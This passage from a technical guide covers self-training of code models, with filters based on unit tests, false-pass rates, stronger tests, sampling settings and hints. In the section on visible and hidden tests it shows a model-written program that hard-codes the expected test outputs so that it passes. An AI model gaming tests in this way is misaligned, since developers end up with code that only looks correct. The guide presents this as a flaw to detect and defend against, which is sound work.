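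On fresh samples, this difference is smaller than it looks. Probabilities must add up to one, so making passing samples more likely already makes the others less likely. Subtracting a fixed average from the rewards doesn't change the expected gradient, but it can make the estimate less noisy. Stale data is a bigger problem, because within a round the model keeps training on samples from an older version of itself and gets no feedback on its newer mistakes.

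Failed samples can also be useful without reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) placed a teacher model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems before a correct one, with short prompts to reconsider in between. LLaMA3-8B averaged 34.0% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 of these sequences, compared with 27.9% after fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the gain was about 3 points.

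In return, the self-training loop is simpler to run. Developers can sample, test and fine-tune in separate steps, use standard fine-tuning software, and inspect the dataset before training on it. The training examples also stay fixed within a round, which makes the process more predictable. Zhou and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can be unstable and reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

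Chaudhry compared the two methods on his number puzzles, using the same training problems and answer checker for both. The base model scored 67.3% on 300 test problems. The table shows each method's average score over three training runs.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% |

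GRPO led by 8 to 11 points, even though Chaudhry tried nine configurations of the filtered fine-tuning on each set of problems and only one of GRPO. On the 73 problems, repeating the filtered fine-tuning for three rounds, with new samples each time, raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%. This closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO, but the gain is only slightly larger than the 2.3-point variation he found when re-evaluating a model on a different machine.

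Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems, which supplied little of the filtered data. Chaudhry did not cap the number of samples per problem, and he suggests that a cap might narrow the gap. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98%, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

Other evidence is more favorable to filtering. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT, a method that trains only on samples with a positive reward, performs competitively with GRPO. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to discarding problems on which every sample fails, which a test filter does automatically. Chaudhry points out that this experiment had about 860,000 problems and drew new samples at every iteration, whereas his filtered runs used at most 100 problems and sampled once or three times. These differences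 may account for much of the disagreement.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, using a unit-test reward for GRPO, on repairing programs with a single faulty line. The pass rate of Qwen3.5-4B rose from 36.5% to 41.2% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and to 55.1% with GRPO. For the 9-billion-parameter version, it rose from 41.2% to 47.9% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and to 63.9% with GRPO.

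GRPO's higher pass rates came with larger edits than filtered fine-tuning produced, and with more changes to code that was already correct. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model changed 15.3 lines per task. GRPO reduced this to 13.8, and filtered fine-tuning reduced it to 10.2. When the researchers gave the untrained model correct programs to fix, it left 30.6% of them unchanged. That share fell to 19.3% after GRPO but rose to 34.9% after filtered fine-tuning.

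## Preparing the tests and estimating how often a pass is wrong

Before training starts, developers can reduce both the false passes caused by weak tests and the false fails caused by faulty tests. They can estimate how many false passes remain by checking a sample of the programs that passed.

### Running a program against its tests

1. Check that the tests work. A known right program should pass all of them, and an empty one should fail.
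2. Extract the program from the model's reply.
3. Run it in a sandbox with no network access and with limits on time and memory.
4. Keep the rationale and program only if every test passes.
5. For each failure, record which test failed and why: a wrong output, an exception, or too much time or memory.

Step 1 can remove many problems. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) used TACO, a large collection of competition problems. Of the 7,918 problems with at least 50 tests and a submitted solution, 1,600 had no solution that passed every test. For those 1,600, either the solutions or the tests were wrong, and there was no evidence that a correct program could pass.

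For step 2, Ni and colleagues took the text between two sets of triple backticks, which usually mark a block of code. This is ambiguous when the rationale also contains code. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) removed the few replies where that happened and used a parser to discard programs with syntax errors from the rest.

Tests with time limits need to run on a machine that isn't busy with other work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked programs by speed against human solutions. When they timed the programs on the machines that were also training the model, the rank of an unchanged program moved by 41 percentile points on average. A correct program that runs close to its time limit could therefore fail just because the machine is busy.

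The failure records from step 5 help find bad tests. If one test rejects nearly every program that passes all the others, the test may be wrong. Many timeouts could mean the time limit is too tight, but the programs may also really be too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that, among wrong programs, 30% of those written by three language models failed because they ran too slowly, compared with 15% of those written by people.

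### Visible and hidden tests

A visible test appears in the prompt, and a hidden test doesn't. Visible tests are useful because they settle details such as the function's name and the order of its arguments. But if all three tests for `second_largest` are in the prompt, a model can write a program that fits them and nothing else:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return {3: 2, 5: 4, -1: -7}[max(nums)]
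```

This program uses the largest number in each test to look up the expected output. Running the same three tests can't show the flaw, and the program's rationale may be about the tests instead of the problem. A hidden test with the list `[3, 1]` would catch it, since the program returns 2 and the right answer is 1.

MBPP doesn't separate visible tests from hidden ones, so NExT used the same tests in the prompt and in the filter. This makes overfitted fixes like those described earlier hard to catch. HumanEvalFix-Plus does separate them, so NExT put only the visible tests in the prompt and used all of the tests to judge the fix. Developers can create the same split in a dataset that lacks one by showing the model one test and hiding the others.

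### Why a pass means less on a hard problem

Suppose correct programs always pass and 5% of wrong programs pass too. The table shows the results for 1,000 samples, depending on how many are correct.

| Samples that are right | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 35 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
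| 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The tests are equally strict in every row. On the harder problems there are simply fewer right programs to outnumber the false passes. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the samples is right, right programs pass with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

When only 2% of samples are right, $b$ would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of passes to be right. False fails also lower the share of passes that are right. If the tests rejected half of the right programs, the 29% in the table would drop to 17%.

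A "false-pass rate" can mean the share of wrong programs that pass or the share of passing programs that are wrong, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. In the 2% row, the first is 5% and the second is 71%.

Capping the number of passes kept per problem also increases the share of false passes. With 1,000 samples from a problem in the 30% row and 1,000 from one in the 2% row, 21% of all the passes are wrong. If the dataset keeps only three passes from each problem, about 41% are wrong on average, because half of the data now comes from the hard problem.

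### Measured rates

He et al. measured this on 1,253 competition problems. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of several models, and checked whether each program was correct by running official tests or submitting it to the contest website. The table shows the percentage of passing programs that were correct, first for TACO's tests and then for HardTests, the stronger set they built. Difficulty 1 is the easiest.

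| Programs written by | Tests | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96.4 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95.2 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 99.8 | 97.0 | 90.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the smaller model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. The same tests were far more reliable for GPT-4o's programs, so the rate of wrong passes measured for one model doesn't apply to another.

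The most recent measurement is from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a widely used training set of software tasks from GitHub. Each task asks for a patch (a set of changes to existing code) that resolves an issue, and hidden tests check the result. They collected 1,854 distinct patches by Qwen3.5-9B that passed, and counted a patch as a false pass only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behavior that the reference fix preserved. By this standard, 26.1% of the passes were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, so the true share could be much higher. The standard also misses patches that fix only part of the issue without breaking anything else.

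False passes were common in SWE-Gym at every difficulty level, making up 19% to 36% of passes, unlike in the worked example. The example assumes that wrong programs pass equally often on every problem, which can't have been true in SWE-Gym. Suppose a quarter of passes are wrong and right patches always pass. Then about 3% of wrong patches pass on a task where one sample in eight passes, compared with about 64% on a task where seven in eight pass. A high pass rate can therefore be a sign of loose tests as well as of an easy task.

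False fails are also common. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran human submissions with known verdicts against the tests in CodeContests, another standard collection of competition problems. The tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems. Many of the tests had invalid inputs, and the dataset had no way to accept more than one correct answer.

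In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejected reasonable fixes. To confirm each case, they had a model write an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. About half of these tests required behavior that the issue didn't ask for, and others required an exact string or interface that the issue never specified. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they added a sentence to one task stating the missing requirement, the model's passes in eight attempts rose from zero to seven.

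### Strengthening the tests

A new test needs an input the problem allows and the correct output for it. EvalPlus, a 2023 project that extended the tests for HumanEval and MBPP, creates inputs by mutating and recombining existing ones, then runs a reference solution to get the outputs. Mutation takes little compute but can produce inputs that break the problem's rules. For `second_largest`, it could turn `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3]`, which has no second-largest number. EvalPlus screens out such inputs with assertions about what each function accepts. CodeContests also used mutation, and Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests followed the rules of their problems.

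Wang and colleagues replaced those tests using two language-model agents. One writes a generator that produces inputs of different sizes and kinds, including cases likely to expose common mistakes. The other writes a validator that checks each input against the problem's rules and reports violations so that the first agent can correct its generator. The validator must accept the sample inputs in the problem statement. This requirement catches most coding errors in the validator, but not a rule it leaves out entirely. The expected outputs come from solutions known to be correct, and a third agent writes a checker for problems with more than one correct answer.

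HardTests uses similar generators and validators and adds two kinds of input. For a problem with answers such as yes and no, it generates inputs that lead to each answer, so a program that always returns `True` can't pass. It also has a model describe plausible flawed solutions and write inputs that would make them fail. Adding these targeted inputs raised the average share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing programs that were correct from 65% to 79%. To check the outputs, HardTests runs up to eight human solutions and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

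Other projects also start from wrong programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) generates inputs meant to break submitted solutions. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found the tests in CodeContests+ too similar to one another and used faulty code to build about 200 more varied tests per problem.

All of these methods work best with a trusted solution, and a lot of code doesn't come with one. In *UnitCoder*, Ma, Shao and colleagues (2025) took functions from a large collection of public code and had a fine-tuned Llama3-70B write tests for them. When a function failed, another model used the error record to revise it until it passed or reached the limit on attempts. This produced more than 500,000 tested programs. The researchers measured the test writer's accuracy on known solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, but the main pipeline doesn't separately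 check each new test. It keeps the test fixed and changes the function, so a wrong test could lead the model to break a correct function.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to find an input on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The agent runs both programs, studies the results over several turns and writes an input generator. A model-written validator then checks that the input is allowed. The researchers kept a validator only if it accepted every test they already trusted. When a problem has a single right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but identifying which one requires a reference solution or a separate calculation.

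In one example, the task is to remove adjacent pairs of numbers from a list and maximize the sum of the differences within the pairs. Two programs passed all of the benchmark's tests, but on the list `[98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]`, one returned 159, which is the largest possible sum, and the other returned 167. The second program sometimes paired numbers that were not adjacent.

A counterexample like this can become a permanent test, but only for problems where someone has found one. Zhang and colleagues turned their counterexamples into 493 new tests on 143 SWE-Gym tasks. Each new test had to accept the reference fix and every passing patch that they hadn't identified as a false pass. In a later sample of passing patches, the new tests caught only a quarter of the false passes, mainly because half of all the false passes were on tasks without new tests.

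### The cost of running more tests

CodeContests has about 193 generated tests per problem. Ahmad and colleagues had about 445,000 programs to check, which could have taken roughly 86 million runs, so they used at most 50 tests per problem, reducing the maximum to about 22 million. Stopping at the first failure saves more runs, especially if the tests that reject the most programs run first, but programs that pass still have to run every test.

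When the number of tests is capped, the choice of which to keep matters. The smallest version of CodeContests+ averages 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as the original CodeContests, yet it has over 80% more problems on which the tests are accurate for both right and wrong programs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues used agreement between programs to choose the best of 64 on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, and found that 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than 64 random ones.

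Writing better tests is cheap compared with training. He et al. spent an average of $0.23 per problem on GPT-4o. The SWE-Gym audit, in which agents ran code in large projects, cost at least $1.30 per task.

### Auditing a sample of passes

A developer can estimate the share of false passes in a dataset without checking all of it.

1. Group the problems by how often the model's samples pass. Draw about 50 passing programs from each group, with no more than one per problem. Include the problems with high pass rates, since their tests may be loose.
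2. Check each program with something other than the tests it has already passed. If the problem comes from a contest website that accepts submissions, submit the program there. Otherwise, compare it with a trusted solution on new, valid inputs. If there is no trusted solution, look for an input that separates it from another passing program.
3. Label each program right, wrong or undetermined. Call it wrong only if a specific input shows the error. The wrong programs give a lower bound, and adding the undetermined ones gives an upper bound.
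4. Have two people judge some of the programs without seeing the labels. When two of Zhang and colleagues did this for 15 confirmed false passes, one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12, so some of the labels may be mistaken.
5. Calculate the wrong share in each group, then weight the groups by how many training examples they supply. Samples of 50 leave a wide margin of error. Ten wrong programs out of 50 give an estimate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. Even if none are wrong, the true rate could be as high as 6%.
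6. Add the inputs that exposed errors to the hidden tests, confirm that the trusted solutions pass them, and run the filter again on the whole dataset. Use new programs for the next audit, because the new tests already reject the ones that led to them.

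## Choosing problems, sample counts and rounds

With the tests in place, a developer has to decide which problems to sample, how many attempts to draw and at what temperature, how many passing solutions to keep from each problem, and how many rounds to run. Most of the evidence comes from three projects: NExT; ReST-EM (EM for expectation-maximization), the method that Singh and colleagues used on APPS; and *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts the sampling temperature between rounds. Their experiments often change several settings at once, so developers still have to make some of these choices by judgment.

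### Which problems to train on

Ni and colleagues sampled fixes from the untrained model and kept only the repair tasks on which at most 10% of its samples passed. This removed about half of the tasks and much of the computation needed for sampling. They selected the tasks once, so a task stayed in the set even after the model had learned to solve it.

For comparison, they trained another model on easy and hard tasks together. The proxy columns in the table show how often smaller models repair the program when given the trained model's rationale. All scores are percentages.

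| Benchmark | Training tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@25 | Proxy pass@1 | Proxy pass@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-R | Hard only | 49.3 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 28.8 | 65.5 |
| MBPP-R | All | 52.1 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 27.4 | 53.4 |
| HumanEvalFix-Plus | Hard only | 42.5 | 69.1 | 76.5 | 38.0 | 73.3 |
| HumanEvalFix-Plus | All | 47.7 | 70.4 | 76.6 | 39.8 | 64.4 |

On MBPP-R, including the easy tasks raised pass@1 by 2.8 points but lowered pass@25 by 6 points. The model trained on all tasks also left more of the training tasks without a passing sample.

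Ni and colleagues conclude that training on hard tasks improves the fix rate in general, but the results on the second benchmark don't support this. The model trained on all tasks did better there at pass@1 and about equally well at pass@25. On both benchmarks, though, training on hard tasks produced better rationales, with a lead of 9 to 12 points at proxy pass@25. Developers who want varied and useful rationales therefore have a reason to leave out the easy problems, but those who will submit a single program per problem should probably keep them.

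A stricter threshold leaves more problems that produce no data. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on competition problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The model solved 379 of these 1,833 problems when sampled another 64 times on each at a temperature of 1.5, so about four fifths produced no training data. Some problems like these may have faulty tests, as the SWE-Gym audit found, so it makes sense to check a few before drawing more samples.

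Neither project tried training only on problems of medium difficulty. On MATH, Singh and colleagues saw the largest gains on test questions that the base model solved 25% to 75% of the time. But they trained on questions of every difficulty, so we can't tell from this result which training questions helped.

### How many samples to draw

If a model passes a problem 10% of the time, 32 independent samples have a 97% chance of including at least one pass. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance is only 28%, and 96 samples raise it to 62%.

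Ni and colleagues drew 96 samples per task in the first round and 32 in each later round. The first round needs more because the untrained model has only the worked examples in its prompt to guide it, and a first dataset with very few passing samples would be a poor basis for later rounds.

Drawing more samples brings more problems into the dataset, but extra passing samples are less useful if they all take the same approach. Gurung and colleagues tested this by varying the number of samples and how they drew them, then fine-tuning on the samples that passed. The table gives each model's average score on hard problems from LiveCodeBench and OJBench, another set of competition problems. No training data came from either benchmark.

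| Training samples per problem | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4, standard temperature | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 64, standard temperature | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4, temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| 64, temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 4, from a tree of approaches | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| 4, from a list of approaches | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |

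Taking sixteen times as many samples made little difference at the standard temperature and none at 1.5, but asking for different approaches made a large difference. In the last row, the model first lists several ways to solve the problem, with a probability for each. In a separate prompt, Gurung and colleagues then give it one approach as a hidden instruction and ask it to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. They discard any reply that mentions the instruction. In the tree version, which they call GROOT, the model lays out its decisions as branches and then follows several different paths through them.

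These methods also solved more problems per sample. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the training problems, compared with 42 for ordinary sampling. But the variety of approaches seems to matter more than the number of solved problems, because the run with 64 samples at temperature 1.5 solved 379 and still produced a much weaker model. The methods need one extra model call per problem. The experiment used problems chosen for their difficulty, and variety may matter less on problems that the model often solves.

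### Why STaR and NExT disagree about temperature

Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to get more training data, but got worse models. More of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the rationales became nonsense and the model stopped improving. However, Ni and colleagues sampled at 0.8 for NExT, which improved over its training rounds.

Lucky passes are probably part of the explanation. Ten random guesses at a five-option question include the right answer 89% of the time. If a wrong program has a 0.1% chance of passing its tests, 32 wrong programs include at least one false pass only 3% of the time. If the tests let through 5% of wrong programs, this rises to 81%, so drawing many varied samples is much safer when the tests are strict.

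Luck explains the arithmetic result less well, because a random number is rarely the right sum. GPT-J may have been able to add small numbers correctly even after writing a garbled rationale, and the filter would then have kept that rationale for training. PaLM 2-L is a much stronger model and probably stays coherent at higher temperatures. Fixing a program also depends more on finding the bug than adding one-digit numbers depends on written working. These explanations are guesses, because neither team ran the other's task at several temperatures.

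The best temperature may also change during training. Zeng and colleagues choose it at the start of each round with a balance score. For problem $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of samples that the filter keeps, $n'_i$ the number of distinct correct ones among them, and $n^\star$ the number of correct samples wanted per problem. The score is

$$bs_i = \min\left(\frac{n'_i}{n^\star},\, 1\right) \cdot \frac{n'_i}{n_i}$$

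When unit tests are the only filter, Zeng and colleagues set the second factor to 1. On APPS they wanted 13,500 examples from 2,627 problems, so $n^\star$ rounds up to 6. A problem with three distinct passing solutions scores 0.5, and one with six or more scores 1. B-STaR tries temperatures from 0.4 to 1.1 and uses the one with the highest average score. On mathematics, a trial on 600 training questions was enough to choose the temperature.

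In the mathematics runs, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth. A weak model needs a low temperature to get enough right answers, while a stronger one gets plenty and starts to repeat itself. Using the final settings from the beginning gave 18.2% on MATH, compared with 27.8% when the settings changed during training. (The mathematics runs also adjusted the threshold of a second, learned filter.)

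On APPS, B-STaR reached 19.6% pass@1, and the best fixed-temperature method reached 17.3%. However, all the fixed-temperature runs on APPS used a low temperature of 0.4. Zeng and colleagues compared fixed temperatures only on mathematics, so a constant 0.8 might have narrowed the gap on code.

### Limiting the passes from each problem

Suppose one problem yields 30 passing solutions and another yields one. Without a cap on solutions per problem, the first problem supplies 30 of the 31 training examples, or 97%. With NExT's cap of three, it supplies three of four, or 75%. With a cap of one, the two problems count equally.

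The capped dataset has about an eighth as many examples. If the number of training steps stays the same, the model sees each remaining example about eight times as often and may memorize it, so the number of steps should be reduced too.

The choice of which three passing programs to keep also matters. If 28 of the 30 programs sort the list and two use a different method, a random choice of three leaves out the second method 81% of the time. Removing near-duplicates first, or picking one program per approach, keeps more of the variety.

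NExT's settings work fairly well together. A task at the 10% threshold yields about three passes in 32 samples, so the cap of three per task has little effect at first. Once the model solves the same task half the time, the cap discards about 13 of 16 passes. When several tasks come from one problem, as in MBPP-R, a cap per task is not enough by itself to limit the number of examples from that problem. Twenty buggy versions of one function, with three passes each, would still give 60 examples.

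Singh and colleagues capped the passing programs at ten per problem, and neither project isolates the effect of the cap. A low cap also raises the share of false passes, so auditing the passing programs becomes more important.

### Restarting or continuing

ReST-EM, like STaR and NExT, fine-tunes the original model in every round instead of continuing from the previous round's weights. Zeng and colleagues favor continuing because they think restarting won't scale to large datasets. They compared the options on APPS with Llama-3-8B. In the table, "optimizer state" means the running averages of past gradients that the training software keeps.

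| Method | Starting point for each round | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on APPS solutions | No rounds | 9.3% | 43.5% |
| ReST-EM | Original model | 14.5% | 43.9% |
| Iterative fine-tuning | Previous weights | 15.2% | 44.3% |
| Online fine-tuning | Previous weights, optimizer state and learning-rate schedule | 17.3% | 45.8% |
| B-STaR | As above, with an adjusted temperature | 19.6% | 49.3% |

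Continuing from the previous weights gained 0.7 points over restarting. Also keeping the optimizer state and schedule added another 2.1 points, but this did not hold for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the four self-training methods scored, in the same order, 16.4%, 17.1%, 16.9% and 18.1%. The choice therefore seems to matter little for the benchmark the model trains on.

Restarting matters more for tasks outside the training set. Singh and colleagues ran both versions with PaLM 2-S*, a PaLM 2 model specialized in code. Scores on APPS were similar, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval. Zeng and colleagues report no second code benchmark, so their comparison would have missed this kind of loss. Restarting is the safer default for a model that has to do anything besides the training task.

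### When to stop

ReST-EM made most of its gain on APPS in the first round. In the second round, scores fell on both APPS and HumanEval, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had only 2,342 APPS problems. On MATH, with 7,500 problems, test scores improved through the third round.

Several smaller rounds can also be better than one large round. On MATH, a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Singh and colleagues don't report this comparison for code, where the drop in the second round might have reversed the result.

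Other projects ran more rounds. NExT ran ten, and STaR needed 36 on GSM8K, though it sampled only one answer per question in each round. Zeng and colleagues found that methods with fixed settings improved a lot in the first round, then slowed and leveled off. Measuring the model after each round is therefore more useful than fixing the number of rounds in advance.

That measurement should include pass@1 and pass@k on held-out problems and the pass rate on training problems. If pass@1 and pass@k both rise, another round is probably worthwhile. If both stay flat for two rounds, the loop has plateaued. If the training pass rate rises while held-out pass@1 falls, the model is overfitting, as happened on APPS.

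Falling diversity is easier to miss, because pass@1 can look good throughout. On MATH, online fine-tuning with only an answer check reached 23.0% at pass@1, compared with 17.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its pass@32 was lower, at 57.2% compared with 60.8%. In a self-training loop, lower diversity also harms later rounds, because with 32 samples per problem, pass@32 on the training set is the share of problems that supply any data.

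Pass@k can hide some of the decline, because a problem counts as solved if just one of its k samples is correct. Zeng and colleagues therefore track whether at least four of 32 samples are correct and different from one another. On APPS, online fine-tuning beat iterative fine-tuning at pass@32 but scored slightly lower on this measure (27.8% against 28.0%).

The measure also affects which model to keep. Ni and colleagues picked the round with the best pass@1. *GASP* (2026), a project that trains coding models by reinforcement learning on problems they generate themselves, picks the checkpoint with the best pass@20. In its runs without rejection sampling, diversity collapsed at different times depending on the random seed, and the runs that stayed diverse longer scored better. This is a reason to measure each run separately instead of copying the stopping point from an earlier one.

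Weak filters make extra rounds riskier. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned code models, mainly the 1.1-billion-parameter SantaCoder, on the models' own programs. They compared no filter, external checks such as whether the code compiles, and filters that used the model's own scores. Every version performed worse at the end than at the start. When the model scored its own programs, its approval scores rose while the programs' correctness fell.

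None of those filters ran unit tests, so the result doesn't show that a test-filtered loop will collapse. But Song and colleagues also show that a filter that accepts everything the model writes is equivalent to no filter. Loose tests could come close to accepting everything while many of the programs are still wrong. If nearly every training sample passes and held-out scores have stopped rising, the next step should be stricter tests or new problems rather than another round.

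### Default settings

These settings suit a first run with a few thousand problems and reasonably strict tests.

| Choice | Default | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Those the base model solves at most 10% of the time, plus easier ones if users will see only one program | Most problems yield no passes, or pass@1 trails a run on all problems |
| Samples | 96 per problem in the first round, then 32 | Many problems have no passes, or new passes repeat old approaches |
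| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.8 | Too high: passing programs come with incoherent rationales. Too low: the samples are nearly identical |
| Cap | 3 to 10 distinct passes per problem | A few problems supply most of the data, or the model memorizes the few examples left |
| Starting weights | The original model in every round | A run that continues from the previous weights does better on the training benchmark and no worse on others |
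| Rounds | Up to 3, with a measurement after each | Too many: held-out pass@1 or pass@k falls. Too few: both are still rising after the third |
| Model to keep | Best held-out pass@1 for single answers, best pass@k for repeated sampling | The chosen model does worse than an earlier round on a second benchmark |

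## Getting training examples from problems the model fails

If every sample for a problem fails, the problem adds nothing to the training data. This happened with about four fifths of Gurung and colleagues' hard competition problems. One remedy is partial credit, a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that this doesn't reliably beat the binary reward. The share of tests a program passes is a poor guide to how close it is to being correct, and different partly correct programs can push the model's weights in directions that cancel out. The alternatives are to help the model solve the problem or to find another use for its failures.

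### Rationalization in STaR

Zelikman and colleagues add rationalization to each round of STaR as follows.

1. Collect the questions that the model answered wrongly on its own.
2. Add the right answer to the prompt as a hint. For CommonsenseQA, this is the word "CORRECT" beside one of the five options. For GSM8K, it is the final number in parentheses after the question.
3. Keep the new rationale only if the model then gives the right answer.
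4. Remove the hint from the prompt, and fine-tune on these rationales together with the unaided ones.

On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the share the model solved without hints also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%. In runs that left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning prompts, accuracy rose more, from 60.9% to 69.9%.

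On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and only 10.7% with it, even though the run with rationalization had 12 more rounds. Hinted rationales covered 1.2% of the questions, probably because knowing the final number gives little help with the two to eight calculations that lead to it.

Rationalization sped up learning most in arithmetic, where the task was to add two numbers of up to five digits. After one round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32%. With hints, the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

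Given a hint $h$, the model samples rationales from $p(r \mid x, h)$ instead of $p(r \mid x)$, so it can produce rationales that it would almost never write unaided. An exact policy-gradient estimate would correct for this by multiplying each hinted sample by $p(r \mid x)/p(r \mid x, h)$, with similar ratios for the answer. STaR omits this correction, which would give almost no weight to the rationales that the hint made possible.

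Many later versions of STaR draw more samples and skip rationalization, according to *AdaSTaR* (2025). However, extra samples yield no training examples from a problem that the model never solves.

### What to use as a hint for code

A hint for a programming problem could be a reference program, a failing test or a partial plan. For example, attempt B at `second_largest` sorted the list without removing duplicates. The reference program would be `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`. The failing test would show that the attempt returned 5 for `[5, 5, 4]` instead of 4. A partial plan might be to remove duplicates before sorting.

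The reference program is the riskiest of these, because the model can copy it. A copied program passes the tests even if the rationale is flawed, so filtering by tests no longer selects for sound rationales. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) shows a model the reference code when asking it to rewrite a weak step in a rationale, but forbids any mention of that code. For example, the model has to write that a hash map seems the best choice and give a reason. This removes the most obvious sign of copying, but the rewritten step may still depend on knowing the answer.

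A failing test reveals much less, and developers already have it. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B feedback on its attempts at 131 LiveCodeBench problems. The feedback was an error message, a failed test or, where one existed, a passing program from another of the model's attempts. Fine-tuning the model on the passing programs it wrote with this help raised its score from 27.9% to 42.7%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

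The paper's own method, SDPO, reached 48.8% without sampling a second program. It recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt with the feedback in the prompt. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the feedback toward these new ones, so the error message can affect the tokens that caused the error.

All these runs trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with half of the tests available during training, so the scores don't show how well the model would do on new problems. The feedback was also less useful for problems the model had never solved, because the only hint available for those is the test output. Before training, the model solved 42.4% with one of its own passing programs as the hint, but only 32.5% with the test output alone. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 models, and did worse on the 1.5-billion-parameter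 Qwen2.5. On KernelBench, a set of tasks on writing fast GPU code, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports 26.3% for SDPO with execution feedback and 30.4% without it.

Partial plans fall between the other two kinds of hint. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) supplies key steps, such as the right data structure or an edge case, and gradually withdraws them during reinforcement learning so that the model doesn't come to rely on them. This beat GRPO by 4.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Hints had a smaller effect in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), where the best LiveCodeBench score with them was 16.5, compared with 15.5 without them.

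A teacher model could write the plans. In *TIPCODER* (2026), the teacher reads a record of a successful repair with the code masked and writes a short tip about what the first attempt missed. The method then checks that the tip leads the student to a program that passes every test. *TIPCODER* uses such tips to guide models at test time, but masking and checking would suit training hints too.

### Justifying a known answer

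A model that knows the answer can write a rationale that explains the answer without showing how to find it. Zelikman and colleagues found STaR rationales that only asserted that the question implied the answer. For code, a similar rationale would name the right algorithm in its first sentence and omit the comparisons and failed ideas that would lead someone to choose it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how hints affect rationales in mathematics. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 problems that it solved some of the time, and counted how often its rationales used ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait" and "maybe".

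| Hint | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
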